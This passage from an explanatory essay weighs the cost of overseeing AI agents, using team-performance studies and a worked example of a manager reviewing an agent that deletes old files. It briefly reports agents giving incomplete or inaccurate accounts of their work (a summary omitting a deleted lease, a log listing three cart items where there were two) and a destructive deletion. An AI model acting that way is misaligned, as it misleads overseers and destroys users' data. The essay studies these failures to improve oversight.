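On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results where people were better than the AI but worsened them where the AI was better, probably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, although only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

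The analysis is now mainly of historical interest for research on agents. Most of the systems recommended an answer, such as whether an X-ray showed a disease, and left the final choice to a person. They did not plan or act. The experiments ended before language-model agents came into ordinary use, and they measured the quality of the result, not the time spent coordinating.

Later experiments on creative work are more encouraging. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had people create advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. The teams with an AI partner produced more per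 person, even though they exchanged more messages.

Neither experiment had the AI do the whole job alone, so neither can show whether the person improved the result. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands did make that comparison, and the human reviewers caught only a few of the commands that the classifier missed. Simulated users with extra information about each task helped Magentic-UI a great deal. Both results fit the older pattern, in which time spent coordinating is worthwhile when the person has information the software lacks or notices something it missed.

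### When more autonomy lowers the total

Greater autonomy may reduce the time a manager spends on coordination. Suppose the manager gives the agent a three-minute briefing, then reviews her 412 files in 21 lists, at two minutes per list. That takes 45 minutes. If she instead spends 10 minutes writing a fuller briefing, lets the agent work alone, and spends 15 minutes on the result, she needs only 25 minutes and saves 20.

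The saving has to cover the extra errors that get through. Let *p* be the chance that the agent makes a serious error, *d* the share of such errors that reviewing the lists would prevent, and *R* the time to put one right. Letting it work alone is cheaper if

*p* × *d* × *R* < 20 minutes.

| Situation | Working alone is cheaper if the chance of a serious error is below |
|---|---|
| Backup available (*R* = 100 minutes), she prevents every error | 20% |
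| Backup available, she prevents half | 40% |
| No backup (*R* = 2,000 minutes of legal work), she prevents every error | 1% |
| No backup, she prevents half | 2% |

The backup raises the acceptable error rate twentyfold, which is far more than most improvements in an agent's reliability would achieve. The table also shows that if approval fatigue means she prevents few errors, the step-by-step arrangement takes 20 minutes of her time and has little benefit. The comparison leaves out irreversible harm, for which a firm limit is safer than relying on an average.

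Reliability therefore lowers the total when errors are rare, easy to notice and easy to undo. Coding with good tests often meets these conditions. METR's trials timed whole tasks, including the briefing, waiting and checking, so their results reflect the total. The slowdown in the first trial and the speed-up in the less reliable follow-up are consistent with a falling total.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Coordination can still take less time, since a manager who stops looking closely saves time on every run. That saving lasts until the agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting the lease.

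Good summaries can reduce reconstruction time in the same way. A summary that cuts the manager's final review from 15 minutes to 3 saves her 12 minutes per run. But with no backup and 2,000 minutes of legal work at stake, the expected loss exceeds that saving if the summary makes her miss a serious error in more than 0.6% of runs. The summary that reported 412 deleted files was short and accurate but omitted the one fact she needed.

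A summary is safer when it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. For example, software can compare the folder before and after the run and list every file that disappeared. The manager can then sort the list by who last opened each file, or open ten of the scans. A summary that the agent writes can repeat the agent's mistakes, as when Magentic-UI's log recorded three items in a shopping cart that held two. Summaries work best when the reader can trace each line to its evidence and when a wrong line would be easy to spot.

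Coordination costs are more likely to rise with autonomy when the work depends on other people's work, the standard of success is unwritten, or an early misunderstanding affects everything after it. In those jobs, a long unattended run spares the manager some interruptions, but she can then check the result only by reconstructing how the agent produced it. Stopping once, early on, to agree on what "old" means may take two minutes and remove most of the risk. The agent can then work alone for the rest of the hour, so a useful checkpoint does not require low autonomy overall.

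Even when each job takes less time, the manager can lose the gain by starting more jobs. If she sets the agent to work on five folders because one takes only 25 minutes, she has five briefings to give and 75 minutes of results to check. The software company's reviewers faced a similar load and responded by commenting on a smaller share of the work. The manager can avoid this by deciding how much she can review properly and running only as many agents as that allows.
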